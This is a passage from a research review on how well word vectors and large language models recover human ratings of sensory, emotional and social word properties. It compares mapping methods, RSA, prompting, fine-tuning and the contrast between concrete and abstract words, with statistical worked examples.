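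All ten kinds of vectors did better than Utsumi's best. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that their larger collection of text, about 3.9 billion words, may explain this. Partial least squares regression may have helped too, since the type of regression made a large difference to Turton's results.

BERT was no better than the grammatical version of skip-gram on average, and the two encoded the same kinds of property. Both predicted ratings for social life, cause and cognition well, and ratings for space and time less well. Chersoni and colleagues conclude that BERT's advantage is that it gives a word different vectors in different sentences, and that averaging those vectors over 1,000 sentences removes this advantage.

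### Differences within a property

An average over a whole property can combine good and bad predictions. A second paper, *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (Turton, Vinson and Smith, 2020), reports R² for each attribute. These are some of the results for the large version of BERT.

| Property | Better predicted | Worse predicted |
|---|---|---|
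| Vision | Biomotion 0.88, Shape 0.86 | Slow 0.47, Dark 0.39 |
| Audition | Music 0.84, Speech 0.83 | High 0.68, Low 0.68 |
| Taste | Taste 0.93 | |
| Spatial | Landmark 0.84, Path 0.77 | Number 0.59, Away 0.57 |
| Social | Human 0.90 | Communication 0.76 |
| Emotion | Unpleasant 0.82, Fearful 0.80 | Happy 0.68, Disgusted 0.67 |

Text vectors predict some spatial ratings better than others. Landmark ratings measure whether a thing has a fixed location, as on a map, which is true of most buildings and mountains. Away ratings measure how strongly a word is associated with movement away from the rater, and few nouns have any obvious connection with that. Chersoni and colleagues also found much better predictions for Landmark, Scene and Path than for the other spatial attributes. The low average for space therefore does not mean that text vectors lack information about places.

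Prediction accuracy also depended more on the attribute than on the model. Turton and colleagues compared BERT with three language models from 2019, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. The variance in R² was 0.011 between attributes and only 0.001 between models, so roughly the same attributes were hard to predict with all four.

### Why the studies disagree about taste and brightness

Taste was the worst-predicted property in Utsumi's results, among the best in Chersoni's, and the best single attribute in the table above. This is partly because Utsumi used Spearman correlation and Turton used R². Most words have taste ratings close to zero. R² depends mainly on predicting the large differences, which are between food and everything else. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so small differences between words with almost no taste, such as "bridge" and "justice", can affect it as much as large ones.

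The effect can be large. Suppose that a share p of the words name foods, and that a program separates them perfectly from the other words but orders the words within each group at random. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, so that their variance is 1/12. The average rank of the foods is then exactly 1/2 above the average rank of the other words, in both the ratings and the predictions. The covariance between the two sets of ranks is therefore p(1 − p)/4, and dividing by the variance gives

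ρ = 3p(1 − p)

If a tenth of the words name foods, the Spearman correlation is only 0.27. But the same predictions have an R² above 0.99 if all the foods have a rating of 5 and the other words vary between 0 and 0.2.

This does not explain Chersoni's result, because that study also used Spearman correlation. To score well on that measure, the predictions must also have ranked many non-food words correctly, perhaps by putting "mouth" above "bridge". Small errors easily change the order of such words, so a less noisy mapping would improve predictions of taste more than those of most other attributes. Using 30 components may have had this effect, but neither study tested it.

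The low scores for brightness seem to come partly from the choice of words. Carter and colleagues combined the Bright and Dark ratings into one scale and trained a network to predict it. On the concrete nouns alone, R² was at most 0.02 for both skip-gram and BERT. The large version of BERT reached 0.60 on another set of ratings, for about 45 nouns such as "snow" and "charcoal" that other researchers had chosen to cover the full range from white to black.

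Most things in the Binder norms are neither especially bright nor especially dark, so there is little variation to predict. But skip-gram reached only 0.09 on the new set, so that type of vector may really contain little information about brightness. All these figures are uncertain because they are based on so few words. Carter and colleagues also put each noun in a phrase such as "the color of charcoal" to give BERT relevant context, but this did not significantly improve the predictions for the new set.

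The Colour rating records only how important colour is, a limitation Utsumi also notes, so a good score for it would not show that the vectors distinguish yellow from blue.

### New words and words in context

A trained mapping can also produce ratings for words that nobody has rated. In their paper on new words, Turton and colleagues did this for the 39,707 words in the Lancaster norms. They used Numberbatch vectors, which are not purely text vectors because they combine skip-gram and GloVe with a database of facts that people compiled. Numberbatch predicted the original ratings with an R² of 0.65, slightly better than GloVe.

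The new ratings are hard to check. The researchers first tested whether the 65 attributes correlated with one another as they did in the original ratings. The correlation patterns were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.985. But this is weak evidence that the new ratings are accurate, because a network trained on the original ratings would tend to reproduce these patterns even if it was often wrong about individual words.

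The comparison with the 11 Lancaster scales is more convincing because people had rated the new words on those scales. Each scale correlated with the predicted Binder attributes in much the same pattern as with the real ones, and the average cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.94. However, cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the correlations, so it would be 1 even if every correlation were half as strong for the new words. Turton and colleagues note that the correlations for the new words were slightly weaker.

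The predicted ratings can also be used to measure how similar two words are. "Law" and "lawyer" are closely associated, but their predicted profiles are very different because one is an abstract idea and the other is a person. On a test of strict similarity, distances between predicted profiles had a correlation of 0.54 with human judgements, compared with 0.44 for skip-gram and 0.41 for GloVe. They did much worse on a test that also counts association. The original Numberbatch vectors did better than the predicted ratings on both tests, so the mapping lost some information, though it made the vectors easier to read.

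A mapping from BERT's vectors can give the same word different ratings in different sentences. Turton and colleagues first averaged each word's vectors over 250 random sentences and, using the best layer for each attribute, got an R² of 0.69. When they instead used ten sentences per word that matched the sense people had rated, such as "arm" as a limb and not a weapon, R² rose to 0.74. They inferred that sense from the ratings themselves, so a little information about the right answers may have leaked into the test.

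A more direct test used ratings of adjectives paired with nouns. People associate "abrasive" with touch much more strongly when it describes sandpaper than when it describes lava (4.81 against 2.37 out of 5). The vectors that BERT computed for the adjective in each pair predicted the ratings with an average R² of 0.73 across five senses. When the researchers averaged each adjective's vectors over its two nouns, R² fell to 0.61. BERT's vectors therefore reflect some of the change in what an adjective brings to mind when the noun changes.

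### Explaining what a classifier uses

Researchers often test word vectors by training a classifier on them, for example to separate animate from inanimate nouns. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain something that distinguishes the two groups, but not what it is. Chersoni and colleagues used human ratings predicted from the vectors to identify the distinguishing information.

They first trained a classifier on the original vectors and recorded its accuracy. They then used the mapping to turn every vector into 65 predicted ratings and trained a second classifier on those. Its weights are readable because each belongs to a named attribute. For animate nouns, the five highest weights were for Face, Body, Human, Speech and Biomotion. For verbs of cooking, the five highest were for Taste, Temperature, Smell, Head and Practice.

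Finally, the researchers measured how much each word's top 20 predicted attributes overlapped with the top 20 for the class. To take an example with only three attributes, suppose the top attributes for positive words are Pleasant, Happy and Benefit, and a word's own are Pleasant, Shape and Happy. The share that match is 1 after one attribute, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three, so the average overlap is 0.72.

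Words that the original classifier correctly placed in a class had more overlap than words it placed there by mistake. The method also helps explain individual errors, such as one classifier's failure to recognise "keen" as a verb for making a sound (it can mean to wail). The word's predicted profile was high on Cognition, Social and Pleasant, which fits the much more common adjective.

Across 26 classification tasks, the classifiers were generally more accurate when members of the class overlapped much more than non-members with its top attributes. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this difference in overlap was 0.65 to 0.78 for GloVe, skip-gram and FastText (a version of skip-gram that also uses parts of words), but only 0.23 to 0.43 for the PPMI vectors.

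This is still indirect evidence about the original classifier, which may use information that the readable classifier's 65 attributes do not cover. That seems likely for verbs like "break", which work both in "the man broke the vase" and in "the vase broke". BERT's vectors identified such verbs with 91 per cent accuracy, but the top attributes were Slow, Complexity, Temperature, Upper limb and Short. Temperature makes some sense, since "warm" and "cool" behave this way, but the list as a whole does not explain the classifier's accuracy.

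### Reading a scale without training on ratings

A mapping needs hundreds of rated words, and a critic could say that it learns the scale from the ratings. Semantic projection, the method that Grand and colleagues used to place animals on a line from small to large, does not have this problem. It sets the weights using only the vectors of a few opposite words:

score(w) = w · (large − small)

In practice, the vector used for "large" is the average of the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge", and the one used for "small" is the average of those for "small", "little" and "tiny". This is a linear mapping like one column of M, but constructing it requires no ratings.

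Subtracting the opposite makes the predictions much more accurate. Suppose that the first number in a word's vector encodes size and the second encodes how strongly the word is associated with talk about size. "Large" is (1, 2), "small" is (−1, 2), "whale" is (1, 0) and "mouse" is (−1, 2). The dot product with "large" alone is 1 for "whale" and 3 for "mouse", which wrongly ranks the mouse as larger. Subtracting "small" from "large" removes what the two words share and leaves (2, 0), which gives scores of 2 for "whale" and −2 for "mouse". In the real experiment, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.47 with both ends of the scale, 0.18 with only the "more" end and 0 with only the "less" end.

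The correlations did not come only from a few extreme cases such as whales and mice. For the 31 combinations of category and feature with significant results, the median correlation was 0.62. When the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each combination, the median fell only to 0.50, and people's agreement with one another fell by a similar amount.

The score of 0.47 is not directly comparable with the 0.77 from Chersoni's mapping. Grand and colleagues compared animals only with other animals and cities only with other cities, so knowing a word's category could not raise the score. Semantic projection also uses only the direction defined by the opposite words. If it fails, a mapping trained on ratings might still find the information along another direction.

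### Why mapping scores and RSA scores are not comparable

BERT's vectors correlated with the Binder ratings at 0.53 in Bavaresco and Fernández's RSA, and at 0.77 by attribute in Chersoni's mapping. The difference does not show that one study found more information than the other, because a mapping can pick out the directions related to an attribute and ignore the rest of the vector, while plain RSA uses the whole vector as it is. Even vectors that encoded every property perfectly could therefore get low RSA scores for each one.

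Multiplying the numbers that encode taste by ten would raise the RSA score for taste without adding any information. An ordinary linear regression would divide the corresponding weights by ten and make the same predictions. Ridge regression and partial least squares are less sensitive to scale than RSA but still depend on it, because both favour directions along which the vectors vary a lot.

The nearest-neighbour regression in Turton's comparison also falls in between. Like RSA, it uses ordinary distances between whole vectors and gives no direction extra weight. Its R² was 0.51, not far below the network's 0.61. A word's closest neighbours can therefore predict its ratings fairly well even when the correlation over all pairs of words is small. RSA also counts the many pairs of unrelated words, such as "lemon" and "justice" or "lemon" and "bridge", and small differences in distance among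 these pairs may have little to do with meaning.

A mapping can also change the distances between words. In an earlier version of his paper, Utsumi sorted the words into 28 clusters, once from the skip-gram vectors and once from the ratings predicted from them. He compared both sets of clusters with the groups that Binder and colleagues had found in the human ratings, using a measure that is 0 when every group stays together. The predicted ratings scored 0.434 and the original vectors 0.459, so the mapping brought the clusters slightly closer to the human ones.

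Utsumi (2018) deliberately uses this effect in *Refining Pretrained Word Embeddings Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The method trains a network to predict the ratings or another target, identifies which numbers in the vectors contributed most to the predictions, and adjusts the vectors accordingly.

RSA is the more useful score for a search engine that ranks documents by the distance between vectors, because the ranking and RSA both depend on whatever dominates those distances. A mapping is more useful for a classifier or language model, which trains further weights on top of its word vectors and can therefore use information that hardly affects the distances.

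## Do large language models recover the sensory properties?

A researcher can prompt a large language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience "thunder" by hearing, or can use a mapping that predicts the rating from the model's internal vectors. These methods measure different things. Prompting can produce poor ratings even if the vectors contain the relevant information, because the model may misinterpret the question or use the scale oddly. A mapping avoids those problems, but only because the researcher has first fitted it to hundreds or thousands of human ratings. Papers often describe both kinds of result as evidence about a model's "representations", which makes them easy to confuse.

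Most of this research uses the Lancaster norms, with their scales for six senses and for actions with five parts of the body.

### Asking a model to rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to rate words. They compared the models' ratings with the Lancaster norms for 4,442 words. For properties that do not involve a particular sense or body part, they used seven scales from the Glasgow norms, which cover 5,553 words. The scales include valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is), concreteness and imageability.

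The models received almost the same instructions as the human raters. When the researchers asked how strongly "you" experience something, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead.

The models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.5 on most of the Glasgow scales, and significantly less well on the Lancaster scales. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for valence and concreteness on the Glasgow scales, but only 0.63 for dominance (how much control a word makes people feel). That was lower than its correlations on the Lancaster scales for touch (0.76) and for actions with the hand or arm (0.66).

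Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less well than another person did.

| Model | Glasgow scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a pattern everyone shares with random noise, and two people's ratings correlate at r. The shared pattern then correlates at √r with one person's ratings. If a model's ratings correlate at q with the shared pattern, they correlate at q√r with one person's. This is higher than r whenever q is above √r. For example, if two people correlate at 0.36, the model only needs a correlation of 0.6 with the shared pattern to do as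 well as a second person. GPT-4 could therefore pass this test on a scale and still follow the shared pattern much less closely than the average of many people's ratings does.

The evidence that actions are harder to recover than senses comes mainly from the OpenAI models. Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare the distances between words in each model with the distances in individual raters' ratings. For the OpenAI models, the average correlation was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between senses and actions.

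Xu and colleagues suggest that texts describe actions less often than other properties, or that knowing about actions depends more on having a body. The procedure may also have contributed, because human raters saw a picture of the five body parts, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which could not take pictures as input, got a description in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which compares other models with the same two sets of norms, leaves out the body-part scales for this reason.

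People also agree less about actions than about the senses. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected new ratings of ambiguous words in sentences. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses and just under 0.5 for actions. This lower agreement cannot explain the whole gap, because the table above already compares each model with human agreement on the same scale.

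### Newer models rate the senses well

Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in 2023. They later tested DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, and got results similar to GPT-4's. More recent models do much better on the sensory properties.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns and compared the results with human ratings from 2017. People had scored from 1 to 7 how strongly they related each noun to 14 things, such as colour, sound and emotion. The table shows Pearson correlations between the human ratings and those of some of the models. The sensory column averages five scales, and the emotion column averages four scales for emotion, thought and values.

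| Model | Sensory | Self-motion | Emotion and thought | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
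| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In the first four models, the sensory scales have the highest correlations, which reverses the order that Xu and colleagues found. There is probably little room for improvement. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that ratings from two separate groups of people would correlate at 0.87 on average across the 14 scales, and at 0.75 to 0.96 on individual scales.

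The two experiments used different words, questions and correlation measures, so better models may not explain the whole difference. But among Google's three open-weight Gemma models, the correlation on the sensory scales rises with size, from −0.09 at 4 billion parameters to 0.70 at 27 billion. The correlations for emotion and social life change much less, especially between the two larger models.

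Self-motion, the only movement scale, is still a weakness, yet Gemma 3 12B has a correlation of 0.69 on it, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.12. Gemini is unlikely to contain less information about movement than Gemma, so its ratings may reflect a different interpretation of the question from the human raters'. A single scale is also weak evidence about actions in general. Newer models have replaced all four commercial models in the table, so these figures may understate what the best models can now do.

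### Did pictures make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues tested whether this difference explains why GPT-4's ratings agreed better with people's than GPT-3.5's did. If it does, the gains should be largest on scales related to vision. They measured how closely each scale was related to vision by correlating its human ratings with the Lancaster ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste, for example.

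The gains did follow this pattern. Across the 18 scales, the relation to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26 per cent in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch, which people rate highly for many visible objects, was among the scales that improved.

But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies have published too little about the training to separate the effects of these differences. A larger text-only model might have improved on the same scales. The Gemma results show that sensory ratings can improve greatly with model size while ratings of emotion and social life change little.

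Qwen3, a text-only model from the Chinese company Alibaba, allows a somewhat closer comparison because it has a counterpart trained with pictures, Qwen3-VL. In the experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, the correlation on the sensory scales was 0.81 for the text-only version with 8 billion parameters and 0.30 for the version trained with pictures. At 4 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.19. The text-only result at 8 billion parameters shows that a model can rate sensory properties well without having learned from pictures. The lower correlations for Qwen3-VL do not show that pictures do harm, because the versions may also differ in other training data.

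That result makes part of the usual interpretation harder to defend. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work of Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that language alone gives a poor account of properties closely tied to the body. They propose testing models of hearing and smell in the same way, to find out whether these senses add anything to language and vision. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains, because if it contains a lot, it is hard to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. Prompting a model is a poor way to answer that question, since a bad rating can have many causes.

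### Reading sensory ratings from vectors

Learned mappings give a more direct answer, and they show that even older word vectors contain a good deal of sensory information. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained small neural networks to predict all 11 Lancaster ratings from a word's vector. They used 34,110 words and phrases, about 64 times as many as in the Binder norms, and kept 15 per cent for the final test. They tried vectors from Word2Vec (a family of methods that includes skip-gram), GloVe, and BERT, which was given each word without a sentence.

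The average squared error was 0.016 or 0.017 for all three networks, on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Always guessing each scale's average gave an error of 0.028, so the networks explained roughly 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings. On the original scale from 0 to 5, their typical error was about 0.63, compared with about 0.84 for guessing the average.

Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors for taste and smell and concluded that text captures these senses well. But small errors are easy to achieve on these scales, because nearly all words are rated close to zero.

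A study of Mandarin that used rank correlations found the opposite order. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected native speakers' ratings on the same 11 scales. They used ridge regression to predict the ratings of 2,859 words from static vectors that other researchers had trained on Chinese web pages and news, and tested each regression on held-out words.

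The average Spearman correlation was 0.62. Vision had the highest, 0.78, and taste the lowest, 0.39. The predictions for individual words were often sensible but less extreme than the human ratings. For "breakfast", people gave an average rating of 4.5 for taste and 3.6 for vision, and the regression predicted 3.0 and 3.3. For "longing", it predicted 3.6 for sensations inside the body, against a human rating of 4.2.

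For comparison, the new ratings correlated at 0.62 on average with an earlier set of Chinese ratings for the words in both sets. This suggests that a correlation of 0.62 misses less sensory information than it first seems to. It does not show that the regression was as good as a second group of people, because the earlier set contains only nouns, and Chen and colleagues fitted and tested the regression on ratings from the same people.

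All five action scales did better here than taste and smell, whereas action scales were the weakest for the OpenAI models. So text carries information about which things people do with their hands or feet, at least in Chinese. The low action scores that Xu and colleagues found may partly reflect how the models answered the questions.

Gupta and colleagues also tested their mapping on invented words such as "sweadles". BERT can compute a vector for any string of letters because it breaks unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. In a survey of 281 students, each question showed seven invented words, and students chose the three most related to one of the senses or body parts. The network had predicted a high rating on that scale for three of the seven.

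The students' choices correlated significantly with the predictions on six of the 11 scales, most strongly for sensations inside the body (0.73) and hearing (0.69). The correlations for touch, smell and three of the five body parts were not significant. The researchers had excluded invented words that were within one letter of a real word or shared its stem, but some of the examples still look a lot like real words. "Crilollering", which had the highest possible prediction for hearing, contains most of "hollering", and "caeduseousness", with a high prediction for sensations inside the body, contains most of "nauseousness". These resemblances may have influenced both the students' choices and BERT's predictions, so the test is weak evidence about sensory information in the vectors of real words.

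Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT are much older and smaller than the models people now use for ratings, but some evidence also comes from inside modern language models. Chlapanis and colleagues analysed two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that turn a model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers called features. Most features are zero for any given input, and features are often easier to interpret than the numbers in the original vector. The researchers prompted the models to list properties of each of the 751 nouns and recorded the features just before the answer began.

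For most of the 14 scales, the best feature's correlation with the human ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers found matching features for the sensory scales too, although the smaller model's own sensory ratings had an average correlation of −0.09 with people's. This model therefore contained sensory information that its ratings did not reflect.

Choosing the best of many features on the same words makes the correlations somewhat too high. But chance alone is unlikely to explain them, because with 751 nouns the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.15. A more serious concern is that a feature that correlated at 0.58 with sensory ratings responds mainly to food, so it may reflect a category of things more than any particular sensation.

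### What fine-tuning changes

If a model has the information but answers badly, a little training on the task should help a lot. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others.

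Before this training, the model's ratings correlated poorly with people's, at 0.32 for touch and −0.08 for vision, even though GPT-4o-mini can process pictures. Afterwards the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the 11 scales, including touch at 0.83. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because its ratings vary so little, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

They also trained a version on Dutch ratings, which covered the six senses but not actions. The table shows how well each version's distances between the test words correlated with those from human ratings.

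| Further training | English words, all 11 scales | Dutch words, six senses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings, 11 scales | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings, six senses | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain carried over from one language to the other. The researchers kept each word and its translation together in either the training or the test data, so the model could not do well simply by reusing the rating of a test word's translation.

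Some of the gain also carried over to actions. On the five action scales alone, training on Dutch ratings of the senses raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.35. Some of this is expected because the scales overlap. In the Chinese norms, for example, ratings of touch correlate with ratings of hand actions at 0.48, and ratings of hearing correlate with ratings of mouth actions at 0.54.

The gain hardly carried over between tasks. A third version learned from 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory properties, but its ratings were no better than the original model's on five of the 11 scales. It improved on touch, but only to 0.53. Wu and colleagues conclude that the type of training task matters. The amount of training may matter too, because the Dutch version learned from 14,148 ratings, nearly 18 times as many examples.

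Wu and colleagues interpret the improvement as a reorganisation of the model's sensorimotor representations, because how accurately the model rated a word before training was almost unrelated to how accurately it rated that word afterwards (a correlation of −0.05). But they measured only the model's answers, not its internal vectors, and correcting a general error could produce the same pattern. For example, if a model rates vision too low for everything visible, the most visible things have the largest errors before training and may have the smallest ones afterwards.

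Ratings for "apple" do not tell a model how strongly people experience "thunder" by hearing. If a model rates "thunder" better after training on other words, it must be using information about thunder that it already had. The improvement on new words therefore suggests that fine-tuning works much like a learned mapping, except that it adjusts the whole model instead of fitting a separate regression. The improvement mainly shows that the original model contained far more sensory information than its ratings reflected.

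### Could the models have seen the ratings?

The Glasgow and Lancaster norms appeared in 2019 and 2020 and are freely available online, so the training data of later language models may include them. A model could then repeat the published ratings without inferring them. The evidence on whether this happened is indirect.

Models did not copy the whole table of ratings. If GPT-4o-mini had memorised the Lancaster norms, its vision ratings would correlate strongly with them, but the correlation was −0.08. The ratings from 2017 include both the sensory and the self-motion scales, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on one and badly on the other. Models could still have learned from some of the ratings, or from the many papers that discuss them. This risk is probably greatest for valence and concreteness, because several research groups have published large sets of those ratings.

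Xu and colleagues checked their results by asking the models for ratings on similar scales from other norms. GPT-4's correlation for valence fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.88. This supports the result for valence but does not rule out contamination, because the other norms had also been public for years. Gemini's correlation for arousal fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.15. Its training data might have included the Glasgow ratings but not the others, or it might have responded differently to the new instructions.

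This problem affects predictions from static vectors less, which is one reason Chen and colleagues used them instead of a large language model. Static vectors depend on which words occur together, so a table of numbers in the training text would have little effect on them. The ratings Chen and colleagues predicted were also new.

Ratings of words in context are another way to test a large model. Trott and Bergen collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, and report that GPT-4's ratings agreed reasonably well with people's. The Lancaster norms have only one set of ratings for "table", so a model that repeated them would give the same ratings for a wooden table and a data table. If a model's ratings change between these two uses in the same way as people's, it cannot have copied that change from the Lancaster norms.

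## Why do the results differ for concrete and abstract words?

Word vectors match some human ratings better among concrete words and others better among abstract words. Part of the reason is statistical. If abstract words all have nearly the same rating for vision, even perfect vectors can't show which of them name more visible things. But that doesn't explain why adding pictures lowers the scores for abstract words, or why language models' descriptions of abstract words differ from people's.

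### High ratings or varied ratings?

Wang and colleagues ran their RSA comparison separately for the 413 concrete and 122 abstract words in the Binder norms. The vectors matched properties such as vision and social life better among concrete words, and properties such as space and cognition better among abstract words. For abstract words, combining text with pictures gave lower scores than text alone on most properties.

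They explain this last result by the average ratings. On eight properties that image vectors capture poorly, including time, emotion and space, abstract words have an average rating of 3.84 and concrete words 3.14. But RSA uses only the differences between words. Adding 0.7 to the emotion rating of every abstract word would not change the distances between them on emotion. So a higher average cannot change a score by itself, because the score depends on how much the ratings vary within each group.

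To see why, suppose that each published rating is the word's true rating T plus independent noise e. The reliability of the ratings is then

reliability = var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)]

A perfect predictor would give the true rating of every word, but researchers can only compare it with T + e. The covariance of T with T + e is var(T), so the highest possible correlation is

var(T) / √{var(T) · [var(T) + var(e)]} = √reliability

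The table shows this calculation for a noise variance of 0.25. The true ratings have a variance of 1.0 in one group of words and 0.10 in the other. The last row is for a predictor whose own errors have a variance of 0.5.

| | True variance 1.0 | True variance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Highest possible correlation | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Correlation for the imperfect predictor | 0.73 | 0.22 |

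The imperfect predictor's typical error is the same size in both groups. Its correlation still falls from 0.73 to 0.22, because errors of that size lower the correlation more when the words hardly differ. In RSA, which roughly squares such correlations, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.80 and 0.29.

These numbers are invented, and the noise is probably too high for the Binder norms. With about 29 raters per word, a noise variance of 0.25 would mean individual ratings of the same word have a standard deviation of 2.7, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 6. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest possible correlations would be 0.96 and 0.75.

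Restricted range fits much of what Wang and colleagues found. Few abstract words name anything visible, so their vision ratings probably vary little. Concrete words include words for people, animals and tools, so they differ greatly in how social they are, but most concrete words have little to do with cognition. The results for space fit this explanation less well. Concrete words name landmarks as well as things that people carry, so their spatial ratings should vary a lot.

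Wang and colleagues report averages for the two groups but not variances, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to restricted range. The small number of abstract words also makes their scores less precise, though it does not lower them on average. For an ordinary correlation near zero, the margin of error is about 0.10 with 413 words and 0.18 with 122.

### A direct test of restricted range

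Chlapanis and colleagues tested this effect in an experiment where 21 language models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. They repeated the analysis on the 378 most abstract nouns, and on random halves of the list to check whether sample size affected the results.

| Nouns | Models' correlation with people | Agreement between two groups of people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 751 | 0.631 | 0.871 | 72.5% |
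| Random half | 0.630 | 0.870 | 72.5% |
| 378 most abstract | 0.543 | 0.751 | 72.4% |

The models did worse on abstract nouns, but agreement between people fell by the same proportion. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models' lower score comes from restricted range.

This probably overstates the case slightly. The agreement between two groups of people equals the reliability of the ratings, but a perfect model could reach the square root of the reliability, which is higher, because the model would add no noise of its own. The models reach about 68 per cent of this higher limit for all the nouns and 63 per cent for the abstract ones. Noise in the human ratings then accounts for about half of the relative drop. The rest could be a real weakness in the models, or their errors may matter more when ratings vary less, as in the last row of the earlier table.

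The drop was also concentrated in individual sensory scales, where abstract nouns probably vary least. When the researchers combined the 14 scales into three broader factors, the average correlation fell only from 0.636 to 0.614.

Restricted range cannot explain why adding pictures lowered the scores for abstract words. The words and ratings were the same with and without pictures, so the highest possible score was the same too.

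### Abstract words have no typical picture

The most obvious explanation is that abstract things like truth can't be photographed. *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (2018) reports that in earlier experiments, multimodal vectors helped with concrete words and made little or no difference to abstract ones. Wang and colleagues used Ridge, which applies weights learned mostly from concrete words to "truth" as well, but the differences that matter among pictures of animals and tools may be irrelevant to how "truth" differs from "irony".

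However, some abstract words have suitable pictures. In *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model* (2015), people judged whether the picture closest to a word's vector suited the word better than a random picture. For "theory", the closest picture showed a shelf full of books. People preferred the closest picture more often for concrete words, but only two of the abstract words were paired with pictures in training. Among words that were never paired with pictures, the gap between concrete and abstract words was smaller, though still large.

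Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a similar experiment by Günther and colleagues in *How direct is the link between words and images?* Günther's group fitted a linear mapping from text vectors to image vectors and used it to choose a picture for each noun. They trained one version on the average of all the pictures of a thing and the other on 20 separate pictures. The table shows how often people preferred the chosen picture to a random one. The nouns differed in how many words close to them in meaning had pictures.

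| Noun | Similar words with pictures | Learned from averages | Learned from separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | None | 52% | 62% |
| Abstract | Few | 64% | 74% |
| Concrete | None | 66% | 73% |
| Concrete | Few | 84% | 76% |
| Concrete | Many | 85% | 77% |

Learning from separate pictures considerably narrowed the gap between concrete and abstract nouns. Averaging the pictures may therefore explain part of the gap, because it removes the details that make a particular scene fit an abstract word.

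Shahmohammadi and colleagues suggest that someone who sees "childhood" next to a picture of children and a picture of a plant can name what is in each picture and choose the one closer in meaning. A program they wrote to do this with text vectors predicted between 67 and 70 per cent of people's choices, and vectors adjusted with visual information were not significantly better. The experiment therefore does not show that people picture abstract words in their minds.

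The same group had earlier developed those adjusted vectors to add visual information while keeping the information in the text vectors. Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) trained a linear mapping on photographs with captions. The mapping adjusts the text vector of each word in a caption. A neural network then processes the adjusted vectors in order and predicts the photograph's image vector. After training, the mapping can adjust the vector of any word, including abstract words that never appear in a caption.

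The table compares the results with those of Picturebook, which uses a search engine to find pictures for each word. The values are correlations with human judgements of how similar two words are.

| Vectors | Most abstract quarter of pairs | Most concrete quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Picturebook | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Picturebook and GloVe | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GloVe adjusted with captioned photographs | 0.55 | 0.59 |

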